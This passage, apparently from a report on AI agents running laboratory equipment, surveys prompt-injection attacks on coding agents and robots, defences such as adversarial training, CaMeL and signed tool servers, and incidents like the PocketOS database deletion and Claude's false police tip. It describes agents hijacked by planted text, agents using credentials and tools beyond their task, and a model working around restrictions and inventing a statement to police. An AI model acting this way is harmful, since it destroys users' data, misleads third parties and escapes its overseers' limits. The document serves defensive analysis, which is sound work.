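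LAP also requires instruments to return measurement records that include the unit, the uncertainty, the calibration used, the exact settings and a digital signature. Without the unit, a reading of 25 could mean degrees, kilopascals or counts per second. The control software will not start a measurement if the calibration has expired. The record can also carry a warning about the sample, for example that it reacts with air, and the next instrument must check this warning before accepting the sample.

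In LAP's threat model, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the fence doesn't help if the safety authority signs without reading. They require the request to show readable values and side effects, not just a hash, but they accept that people will tire of frequent requests. They therefore propose standing policies for common actions and individual approvals for rare, hazardous ones. That is probably right, but many actions on irreplaceable samples would then go ahead without anyone checking them first.

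A laboratory could also sign a description that gives a dangerous function too low a hazard class. The signature would be valid, so checking it wouldn't reveal the mistake. The proposed remedy is a shared list of minimum hazard classes, which doesn't exist yet.

LAP assumes that a compromised agent can still do harm within its authority. The same applies to an honest agent misled by planted text. It could dispense the wrong volume of dye without needing a token, because pipetting dye is routine. To catch dangerous sequences of individually safe steps, LAP needs an additional coordinator that sees the whole workflow. A central check on commands, such as the MCP proxy in a trapped-ion laboratory at Duke University, can also limit what a misled agent can do.

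### What a signature can establish about a server

The microscope framework and LAP mostly protect the instrument from a bad request. Server attestation instead helps the host decide whether to trust the server. Metere (2026) points out in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that an encrypted web connection confirms the server's address, and a login confirms that the user may use the server. Neither shows that the laboratory has approved the server as a source of tools.

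Metere works for Enclawed, which makes the software he describes. In his scheme, a server publishes a signed document with its identity and how sensitive the data it handles may be. The host checks the signature against a fixed list of trusted signers. It then allows calls only to tools the laboratory has approved for that server, and records each decision in a log that reveals tampering. The strict version blocks a server that fails the check, while the open version only warns the user.

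This would help with several of the problems Li and Gao found. Someone who took over an abandoned GitHub account could copy the server's name but couldn't sign a new document with a trusted key. The list of approved tools would also limit the damage from a legitimate server that offers more tools than the laboratory needs. For example, a plate-reader server could keep its measuring tool while the host blocked a tool that deletes old readings.

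The list of approved tools may be the more useful part for now, because public servers don't yet publish these documents. The project began as a way to use Google's Gmail server safely, but that server doesn't publish one either. Enclawed uses its own signed connector instead and relies mostly on the list for protection.

Metere reports that the host rejected all 27,025 different tool names that a language model invented to get past the list, and all 14,378 forged documents. These results are unsurprising, since the host accepts only exact names and the model had no signing key. The tests were more informative in exposing a flaw in an earlier version, which hadn't properly tied a document to the server's address.

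Metere says that the scheme doesn't stop an approved server from misbehaving within its approved tools or inspect the data that passes through. The scheme also leaves a gap for poisoned descriptions, because the signed document doesn't include the tool descriptions, and tools that the host would refuse to run are still visible to the model. Tool shadowing works without the attacker's tool running, so a properly signed literature-search server could still mislead the model about how much dye to dispense. The call would then go to the liquid handler's own server, which the laboratory has also approved.

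## Planted text that took over coding agents and robots

A laboratory could ask an agent to check the code in a stranger's connector or data-analysis package for problems before installing it. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, showed that this precaution can give an attacker control of the computer. Two of its scientists, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov, asked coding agents to check an untrusted software library for security flaws. Text in the library misled the agents into running the attacker's program on the user's machine.

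### Coding agents that reviewed a hostile library

The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. According to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*, both ran in their ordinary configuration, using a mode where an automatic check approves commands that look safe. The user saw no warning or permission request.

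Security engineers call the result remote code execution, meaning an outsider can run commands of their choice on someone else's computer. On a laboratory computer, those commands could reach saved passwords, experimental data and any instrument that accepts commands from local programs, as the bridge in dos Reis and Dravid's microscope framework does by default. Biomni's code, which has full system privileges, would give an attacker much the same access.

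Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that Khlaaf and Milanov told both companies about the problem and offered to help verify it, although neither company's disclosure policy covers this kind of finding. Neither had answered ITPro's request for comment when the article appeared, so it isn't clear whether either has changed its product in response.

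The demonstration proves that the attack is possible, but its success rate is unknown because the institute does not give the number of attempts. Trajectory Labs recorded no successes against Claude models with the automatic check on. These results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured how often a set of attacks worked, while Khlaaf and Milanov looked for one that would. A real attacker also needs only one. Khlaaf and Milanov's text worked without modification on all four models, which two companies had trained separately, so the weakness is unlikely to be specific to one product.

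The AI Now Institute argues that nobody can fix this weakness within the model. It advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, an outside expert interviewed by Infosecurity Magazine, agrees that training won't remove the weakness but says agents can still be useful for security work. Mahammadli blames a common setup in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to protect it.

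This objection seems mostly right for a laboratory. An agent can review a library inside a sandbox with no network connection or passwords, so a successful attacker would control an almost empty container. But the agent could still report that the hostile library is safe, and someone might install it on that basis. The institute also warns against using such an agent's output for safety-critical decisions, which covers this case.

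### Simulated robots in a kitchen

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested planted text on simulated robots that shared a language model and worked in the same virtual kitchen. The robots' control system, LLaMAR, uses the model in three modules, which divide a job into subtasks, choose each robot's next action and judge whether a subtask is complete. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers carried out 252 runs in all, but only five for most combinations of job, wording and route.

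The planted text reached the robot either directly, as part of the job description, or indirectly, as part of what the robot observed, as if it had read a notice on the counter. The attacker wanted the robot either to break two objects or to carry out four steps in a set order. Attack success rate here means the share of the attacker's steps that the robots completed, so breaking one of the two objects counts as 50%.

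| Attacker's aim | Text in the job description | Text in what the robot observed |
|---|---|---|
| Break two objects, average of five wordings | 44% | 46% |
| Break two objects, average of three wordings | 57% | 63% |
| Complete four ordered steps, same three wordings | 45% | 15% |

Text in the robot's surroundings worked as well as text in its instructions for the simple aim, but was much less effective for the longer sequence. Nagaraja and colleagues explain that observed text reached only the module that chooses actions, while the planning module kept producing legitimate subtasks. This is only modest reassurance for a laboratory, because a single wrong transfer can use up a sample.

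In 44 of the 80 runs with a single robot, the attacker at least partly succeeded and the job failed. The attacker and the job both succeeded in 10 runs, only the job succeeded in 6, and neither succeeded in 20. The researchers call the first outcome a "full hijack", but it seems to include runs in which the robot broke only one of the two objects. Some of the jobs would have failed without the attack, since an undisturbed robot finished this job in only seven runs out of ten.

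The ten runs in which both succeeded would be the hardest to notice, because a supervisor who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would find nothing wrong. In tests with teams of robots, this happened in 13 of 30 runs.

Other runs show why a robot may not be able to recover from an attack. One job was to put away a plate, a bowl and a mug, and the mug was also one of the attacker's targets. In 19 of 20 runs, the robot broke the mug before it could put it away. In some of these runs, it then put away the other two items but could no longer finish the job. Similarly, a laboratory robot that discarded the only tube of a sample could resume its protocol but not complete it.

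In the single-robot tests, the simulator rejected only one harmful action that the model attempted, because a physical precondition wasn't met. Nagaraja and colleagues deliberately tested a system without safety filters and inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it, so they describe their rates for observed text as an upper bound.

### How one robot's input affected another

LLaMAR normally chooses actions for all its robots in one model call, and the prompt lists their observations in a fixed order. When the planted text was in the first robot's observations, the second robot took at least one harmful action in all five runs, although its own observations contained no planted text. When the text was in the second robot's observations, the first robot never took a harmful action. The effect therefore seems to depend on the order of the observations in the prompt.

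The researchers then gave each robot its own model call. When they repeated the test with one shared call, the second robot misbehaved in three of five runs, compared with none when the calls were separate. This difference alone isn't strong evidence, because even if separate calls made no difference, all three cases would fall on the shared-call side about one time in twelve. But the first five runs and a further test with three robots point the same way, so the effect is probably real.

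Even with separate calls, the robots shared a plan and a memory. In one of five further runs, a text written to get around the separation caused the second robot to break an object. Reading the second robot's stated reasons would have revealed a problem earlier, because they included a danger it hadn't observed. The planted story appeared in its reasoning in four of the five runs, usually while the robot was still acting correctly.

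Many laboratory agents also combine material from several sources in one model call. A supplier's note in the same conversation as an instrument's status message can affect the command to the instrument, even when the status message is accurate. Nagaraja and colleagues recommend keeping each agent's inputs separate and putting untrusted material last. Developers can easily change the order, but that can't help when the model needs the untrusted material to choose its next action.

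### Printed text and a physical car

*Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, describes experiments by a team led by the university on text that drones and self-driving cars read through their cameras. The experiments used GPT-4o and InternVL, an open model that can run on a robot's own hardware. The attacker had no access to the software and could only place text in the scene.

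| Task | Setting | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drone follows an object | Simulator | 95.5% |
| Car chooses how to drive | Photographs of real roads | 81.8% |
| Drone makes an emergency landing | Simulator | 68.1% |

The university's article gives no trial counts, so the margin of error for these percentages is unknown. They are also the best results from software-optimised attacks, and a casual attacker would presumably do worse.

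In another experiment, the researchers put printed text in a university corridor where a small robotic car was driving itself, and the text overrode the car's navigation. The attack also worked under different lighting. The article gives no success rate for this experiment, but the result shows that the attack can work with printed text and a real camera, which Nagaraja and colleagues' simulation could not show.

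A robot that uses a camera to identify bottles has to read their labels, so anyone who can send the laboratory a bottle can pass text to the robot's model. A barcode reader is much safer in this respect because it gives the model only an identifier.

### What the tests imply for laboratory agents

Researchers have begun to study attacks on scientific agents. *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (2026), for example, evaluates attacks and defences in long tasks for chemistry and materials agents. But there seems to be no published test in which planted instructions reached an agent controlling working laboratory equipment, so for now the risk to such an agent is inferred from attacks on coding agents and robots.

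The coding demonstration applies almost directly to any laboratory agent that can run commands on its host computer. A laboratory agent uses the same kind of model, which receives instructions and data in one stream, and it may even be Claude Code or Codex with extra connectors. It also routinely reads material from strangers.

It is less obvious that a deceived model could operate an instrument. In a survey of attacks on robots, *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, Huang, V B and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker must get the model to produce a command that the machine can execute. Many traditional jailbreaks fail on robots because the model calls functions that don't exist. MCP probably makes the attack easier, because each server gives the model a list of valid commands and their inputs. The attacker would still need to know something about the laboratory to cause a particular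 result, such as spoiling one experiment without affecting the others.

The survey also notes that moving forward is harmless in an open space and dangerous near a cliff, so a filter that checks only the command can't determine whether it is safe. The range checks in dos Reis and Dravid's microscope server have the same limitation.

The success rates do not carry over to a laboratory because they depend on the model, the harness, the wording and the attacker's effort, all of which would differ there. Most of the robot results also come from old models.

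Even for a single current model, behaviour in conversation can be a poor guide to behaviour with a robot. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven laboratory and household tasks with no attacker. Each instruction was harmless, but something in the scene made it unsafe to follow. For example, one instruction was to put items that needed cooling into a reagent fridge, but one of the items was a bacterial culture. If the model declined, a simulated operator insisted up to three times.

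When models only had to advise what a robot should do, they chose the unsafe action in 14% of episodes. When they controlled a simulated arm, the rate was 47% overall and 42% on laboratory tasks. Three open-weight models accounted for the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, while the Claude and GPT models showed no measurable change as a group. In 73% of all unsafe episodes, the model's output had identified the hazard before the unsafe action.

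These models were following their operator's instructions, not planted text, so the figures don't measure injection. But they suggest that a laboratory using an open-weight model can't rely on tests done in chat. The laboratory would need to plant harmless test instructions in its own sample records and instrument messages, run the agent in simulation and count its wrong actions.

### Training models to resist

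One response is to train the model on attacks until it learns to ignore them. In the largest published effort, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI trained a model to attack other models. This training used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward.

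Each round of training starts with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code. GPT-Red is allowed to change one piece of outside material that the defending model will read, such as a search result. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. Software then checks that the final attack changes only what a real attacker could change, inserts it and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, while the defender earns one only if it resists the attack and finishes the original task, so it can't do well by refusing to work.

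OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and Wallace and colleagues report several tests of the result.

| Test of GPT-5.6 against indirect injection | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Attacks that people wrote for a 2025 competition | None, after correcting one grading error |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Below 4% |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole domain kept out of training | From about 11% to just under 50% |

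The first result is the least informative because people wrote those attacks for earlier models. In the second test, GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6, which had no additional safeguards. The third result is the most worrying, although the test is harder than everyday use because it includes attacks that researchers chose for their strength, and some of the apparent successes are grading errors. Still, a laboratory's records and instruments would also be unfamiliar to the model.

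OpenAI built both the attacker and the defender, but its figures are roughly consistent with the 5.83% that Trajectory Labs recorded for GPT-5.6 Sol in different scenarios.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Like a laboratory's purchasing assistant, the agent could spend money and change other people's orders.

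A laboratory can benefit from training by choosing a newer model, without redesigning anything. The work falls mainly on the developer, which has to repeat the training as models and attacks change. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had contributed to every main model since GPT-5.2, yet the AI Now Institute's attack worked on GPT-5.5. Whether it works on GPT-5.6 is unknown. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that robustness is "far from solved" and that GPT-Red has had less training with images and with attacks that extend over several turns. Both gaps matter for an agent that watches instruments through a camera during a long experiment.

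### Two hundred hostile texts

A low success rate can still produce a high risk if an agent meets many attacks. Suppose each hostile text succeeds with probability $p$, and the outcome of one doesn't affect another. The chance that a single text fails is $1-p$, so the chance that all $n$ texts fail is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $n = 200$, this gives

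$$P = 1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 1 - 0.134 \approx 87\%$$

An agent that resists 99% of planted texts would thus probably fail at least once in 200. The chance of at least one failure passes 50% at the 69th text. Keeping that chance below 5% over 200 texts would require each text to have a success rate under about 0.026%, or one in 3,900. Testers would need about 11,700 independent attempts without a success to confirm a rate that low at 95% confidence, whereas Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against each model.

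Here $n$ is the number of hostile texts the agent reads, not the total number of texts. If one document in a thousand were hostile, the agent would have to read about 200,000 documents to encounter 200 hostile ones. Nobody has measured that proportion for scientific papers or sample records, so we can't use this calculation to estimate the risk for a particular laboratory.

The texts may also not be independent. If an attacker puts 200 copies of the same text in a database, they will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where all 200 always have the same outcome, the chance of at least one success stays at 1%. Uncertainty about the model has a similar effect. Suppose a laboratory's model is equally likely to be immune to a family of attacks or to fall for 2% of them. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 200 is

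$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-0.98^{200}\right) \approx 49\%$$

Planted text that works on one laboratory's system is also likely to work on those of other laboratories using the same model, and the AI Now Institute's text worked unchanged on four models. Many laboratories could therefore have an incident in the same week, even if most weeks passed without one.

The assumption also fails when an attacker learns from failures, because $p$ then rises from one attempt to the next and a calculation based on the first attempt underestimates the risk. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that revised its text after seeing the defender's responses succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts. An outsider who plants a note in a public dataset may never find out what happened, but someone who can use the laboratory's assistant can watch it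 respond. That feedback is a good reason to limit how many attempts one person can make.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

The other response is to assume that some text will deceive the model and to restrict what can follow. CaMeL, the two-model design that Supabase suggests, comes from Google DeepMind and its academic partners. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. For the blue dye, the program might look like this:

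```
papers  = search_literature("blue dye absorbance")
limits  = extract(papers, "lowest and highest concentration")
bottles = find_samples("blue dye")
volumes = dilution_series(bottles, limits)
dispense(volumes)
```

The `extract` step uses a second model, which reads the papers and returns two numbers but can't call tools. A planted sentence in a paper could make the numbers wrong, but it couldn't add a command to empty another bottle, because the model that wrote the program doesn't read the paper.

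CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, also records where each value came from and who may see it. Since `limits` came from the web, the record for `volumes` also lists the web as a source. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the laboratory's policies. One policy might require a person to approve any volume that depends on a web page, and another might keep unpublished results out of search queries.

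Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. Unlike a low attack success rate, the guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks the testers tried. However, it covers only what the security policies forbid, and somebody has to write those policies. If the policies require approval too often, users may stop reading the requests.

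The fixed program is also a poor fit for some scientific work. Coscientist corrected its code for the heater-shaker after consulting the manual. In CaMeL, the planning model couldn't read the manual unless the laboratory chose to trust it. An agent that chooses its next experiment from measured numbers should have less trouble, because software can pass on the numbers without any text.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six simpler options in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The six patterns would apply to the dye request roughly as follows.

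| Pattern | How it would work | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it opens a paper | Change the contents of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each paper and returns only a number | Make that paper's number wrong |
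| Two models | One model calls tools, and another reads the papers | Corrupt a value that software passes between them |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that software can check, as in CaMeL | Corrupt a value that the policies allow |
| Context minimisation | Software removes text from the conversation when the task no longer needs it | Affect steps before the removal |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support these patterns by reasoning about what each one makes impossible and working through example applications. Unlike the evidence for training, theirs doesn't include measured success rates. They accept that every pattern makes an agent less flexible, and they doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models. For a laboratory, this favours several narrow assistants over one general-purpose assistant. For instance, an inventory assistant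 could use the action selector, while a literature assistant reads papers in a separate session with no access to instruments.

A laboratory can also enforce limits beneath the agent. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes enforcing them in the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls access to files and the network. This could help against attacks like the AI Now Institute's, because a hostile program needs the kernel to open a file or a network connection. It would be less useful against a command to the liquid handler that is normal except for a wrong volume.

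Training and restriction give little protection against false data, which can mislead an agent without hidden instructions. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested research agents based on Claude, Codex and Gemini in 450 runs on five topics, during which the agents could come across poisoned datasets. The attack succeeded completely in 31% of the runs with Codex, the most resistant of the three. For the dye request, CaMeL would let a false concentration range through as two ordinary numbers, because the researcher had asked for that range. Comparing several independent papers would help, as would measuring one diluted sample before filling the whole plate.

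## Agents that deleted data or exceeded their instructions with no attacker present

An agent can also do serious damage when nothing it reads is malicious. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. In 2026 coding agents wiped at least two more live databases, and Anthropic found that Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended.

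### The nine-second deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the system that customers don't use. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, published about 30 hours later. He wrote that the agent came across a credential that didn't match and, without being asked to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files.

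The volume was at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems, so the agent needed a Railway access token. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses, but anyone holding it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command with the token and the volume's identifier to Railway's API, which accepts commands from other programs. Railway's software deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

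When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed only the staging environment would be affected and hadn't checked. This explanation fits the events but may not be the real cause, because a model asked about an earlier action writes a plausible explanation from the conversation. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, advises readers to treat such details with caution. The command itself is firmer evidence because Crane and Railway both published it.

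The agent's reply also quoted a standing instruction never to run destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked. Git is a program that tracks versions of source code, so the instruction didn't strictly cover deleting a volume at a hosting company, although any engineer would have understood the intention. Crane concludes that the systems receiving the commands have to enforce the limits, but says little about PocketOS's decision to keep a token in a file the agent could open.

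Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a token with less authority. Crane writes that every Railway token has full authority and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens for a whole account, a single workspace or a single project, and the project tokens can also be limited to one environment. PocketOS had the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's website didn't make the choice obvious.

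Narrower tokens did exist, but these three kinds differ in which systems they can reach, not in what they can do there. A token for changing a live service's web addresses would presumably have to reach the live project, and might then have been able to delete the volume too. Abdelwahab mentions a fourth option with finer permissions, designed for outside applications that act on a user's behalf. Crane overstated the case, but Railway's answer mostly doesn't refute the central complaint that a token for one job could do a quite different one.

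### What happened to the backups

Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, according to Crane, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Restoring the old copy left the payment system billing newer clients whose accounts no longer existed in the database.

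Railway had recovered all the data by 29 April, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Crane's post predates the recovery, so an account based on it alone overstates the loss. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" of every customer's data in case of hardware failure, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. So for several days PocketOS worked from a three-month-old copy although a complete one existed, and Railway couldn't tell Crane whether it could restore anything.

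In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. So at least one employee already knew about this difference, yet the company's chief executive told Crane that such a deletion shouldn't have been possible.

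A later case suggests that the PocketOS recovery didn't set a precedent. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the Railway customer docrocket-mad reported accidentally deleting the contents of a live database. The first reply was that Railway could do nothing without backups that the customer had made or turned on. The customer then cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for an engineer to review the case. Copies that a hosting company keeps for its own emergencies are worth asking about, but customers can't rely on them.

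Railway has since changed its API to delay deletions by 48 hours, as its dashboard does, and it delays the deletion of backups too. Its documentation also describes an optional service that continuously copies a log of the database's changes to separate storage, so a customer can restore the database to a chosen moment, such as the minute before a deletion. Restoring an ordinary backup removes any backups made after it, so someone who hurriedly restores an old copy could lose a better one.

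### A live database in place of a disposable one

Crane stressed that PocketOS was using an expensive flagship model because he expected people to argue that a better one would have behaved differently. Three months later, a newer model wiped another live database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the deletion to 28 July and attributes it to Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code. The agent was repairing the structure of a Supabase database for a developer's personal project.

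In a short, angry Reddit post, the developer wrote that the agent wiped the entire database within ten minutes of their trying Claude Code for the first time, and that weaker models had worked on the same project without ever doing this. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, to compare two versions of the structure. Prisma can do this with a "shadow database", a disposable one that it empties first. The agent's command gave the address of the live database as the shadow database, so Prisma deleted all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

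It isn't clear whether the model misidentified the live database as a test one or identified it correctly but put its address in the wrong place. Either way, the mistake would have been hard for a person to catch. The PocketOS agent sent an explicit instruction to delete a volume, but this command, `prisma migrate diff`, sounds as though it only reports differences. A developer asked to approve it would have had to notice that one long address was wrong.

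The PocketOS agent got its access by searching for a credential that nobody had given it for the task, while this developer had deliberately given their agent access to the live database.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for PocketOS because it comes from one anonymous developer, and there is no detailed reply like Railway's. Neither case shows how often agents do this, but together they make it hard to argue that buying the newest model is enough protection.

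In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post published two days after the July incident, Will Madden of Prisma (2026) argues that such deletions are failures of tools, not of agents. The next version, Prisma 8, has no shadow database and no command for resetting a database. Madden is advertising a product, but is also conceding a weakness in the old one. The argument fits the July case well, because the agent couldn't have made this particular mistake without a shadow database. It fits PocketOS less well, because the lack of a safer tool doesn't explain why an agent with a credential problem searched unrelated files. An agent with full access to a database can also still delete its tables with ordinary SQL.

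### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts a broader set of cases from the company's own testing into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic names almost none of the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

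Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The PocketOS agent's search for a token looks like the same behaviour, because the agent had already met one obstacle and treated the missing permission as another.

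*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Anthropic found the cases. In July 2026, the company began reviewing records of its cybersecurity tests, in which Claude is supposed to attack a test system without internet access. It then widened the review to other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, including some where it was meant to have access. Anthropic hasn't finished the review. Rijo points out that the company doesn't reveal how many incidents it found or how many records it examined, so outsiders can't calculate an incident rate.

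In the best-documented case, which did not involve persistence, Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It claimed to remember seeing someone near the scene who matched the killer's description, although the site gave no such description.

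The model had no restriction to work around. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A false police tip is arguably destructive, but the instructions left that judgement to the model. The rule about git commands at PocketOS had a similar weakness. Anyone who writes a list of forbidden actions has to think of each one in advance. A list of permitted actions avoids this problem because anything left off it is forbidden.

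The police found that their website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators, and they saw no sign of a breach. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They accepted that their own safeguards had limited the impact but said this didn't make the incident less serious, since unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

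Most of the delay was in detection, which is the more worrying part. Anthropic took ten weeks to notice a false statement to the police, even though it had made the model, designed the test and held the complete record of it. It shut down the automated process responsible only after discovering the tip, which suggests that the process had remained in use throughout that time.

Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September. The police findings support this for the tip, though its impact was minimal because of a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control. For the unnamed organisations, outsiders have only Anthropic's assessment. The Straits Times also mentions a far worse case, in which an OpenAI agent broke out of a security test and breached systems at Hugging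 Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In response, Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing Claude's training. Rijo reports that a new blocking tool stopped every case in the report, which is encouraging but a weak test, because Anthropic presumably knew those cases when it built the tool. The suspension should prevent these actions while it lasts, since all four kinds require a connection to somebody else's system. It doesn't cover customers' agents, many of which would be useless without the internet.

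### Which single change would have prevented the harm

In each case a model made a mistake, but other people's decisions determined how far the mistake could spread.

| | PocketOS, April 2026 | Personal project, July 2026 | Philadelphia tip, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | Deleted a volume as a repair, apparently without checking what it held | Gave the live address where Prisma expected a disposable database | Invented a witness's statement |
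| Excessive permission | A token for web addresses could delete volumes | The agent had full access to live data | The agent could submit forms on public websites |
| Weak separation of test and live systems | An agent working in staging could reach production | Prisma accepted a live database as a disposable one | The test ran on real websites |
| Recovery | The visible backups vanished with the volume, and Railway restored the data days later | The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content | A spam filter contained the tip, and Anthropic took 72 days to notice it |
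| Most useful single change | A delay before deletion takes effect | A copy of the database for the agent to work on | A block on form submissions, enforced outside the model |

For PocketOS, a 48-hour delay seems better than a narrower token because it works whichever credential the agent finds, and Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. A confirmation step would have been less certain to work. One of Crane's suggestions is to make the caller type the volume's name, but the agent already had the volume's identifier and could probably have supplied the name too. Another, approval by text message or email, would at least reach a person, although most of the testers in Anthropic's permission study approved a clearly dangerous command.

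Abdelwahab instead recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived tokens. This would reduce the number of powerful tokens that people leave in files. But Abdelwahab's claim that an agent therefore can't go rogue is too strong. An agent could still choose the wrong tool, or find an old token on the same computer and use it to bypass the server, as this agent bypassed the safeguards in Railway's dashboard.

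The July deletion is harder to prevent with permissions alone. A read-only role would have stopped it, but would also have blocked the changes to the database's structure that the developer had asked for. The agent could have made the same repair on a copy, and even emptied that copy, without losing any live data. The developer could then have applied the finished change to the live database. This works only if the agent can't find the live database's address, since the PocketOS agent was also supposed to be working on a test system.

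Neither a delay nor a backup would have helped much with the police tip. A 48-hour delay is useless if nobody looks for 72 days, and a backup cannot withdraw a message that somebody has read. The block had to stop the form before it left Anthropic's network. It would also have worked whether or not the model judged the action to be destructive.

A laboratory can sometimes restore a deleted sample record, but it can't restore a consumed sample. If an agent deletes the inventory, the previous night's backup will restore most of it, but the recorded volumes will be wrong for every tube used since, just as PocketOS's old copy was wrong about its newest clients. To protect the samples, the laboratory can require approval before a command uses one up and keep part of each irreplaceable sample in reserve in a freezer that the robot can't reach.

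## A trapped-ion laboratory that checks every command before it runs

A physics laboratory at Duke University lets a language model write its own control programs but puts an authorization gate between the model and the equipment. *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, an article from the National Quantum Laboratory (QLab) in Maryland, introduces the system, which Duanyang Wang and four colleagues at Duke and Maryland described in June 2026. The agent is based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each of its tool calls needs a token, a digital permit valid only for that exact call, before it can reach the hardware.

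Electric fields inside a vacuum chamber hold a calcium ion and a charged molecule made of calcium, oxygen and hydrogen. Lasers cool the pair until they almost stop moving, then set and read the calcium ion's quantum state.

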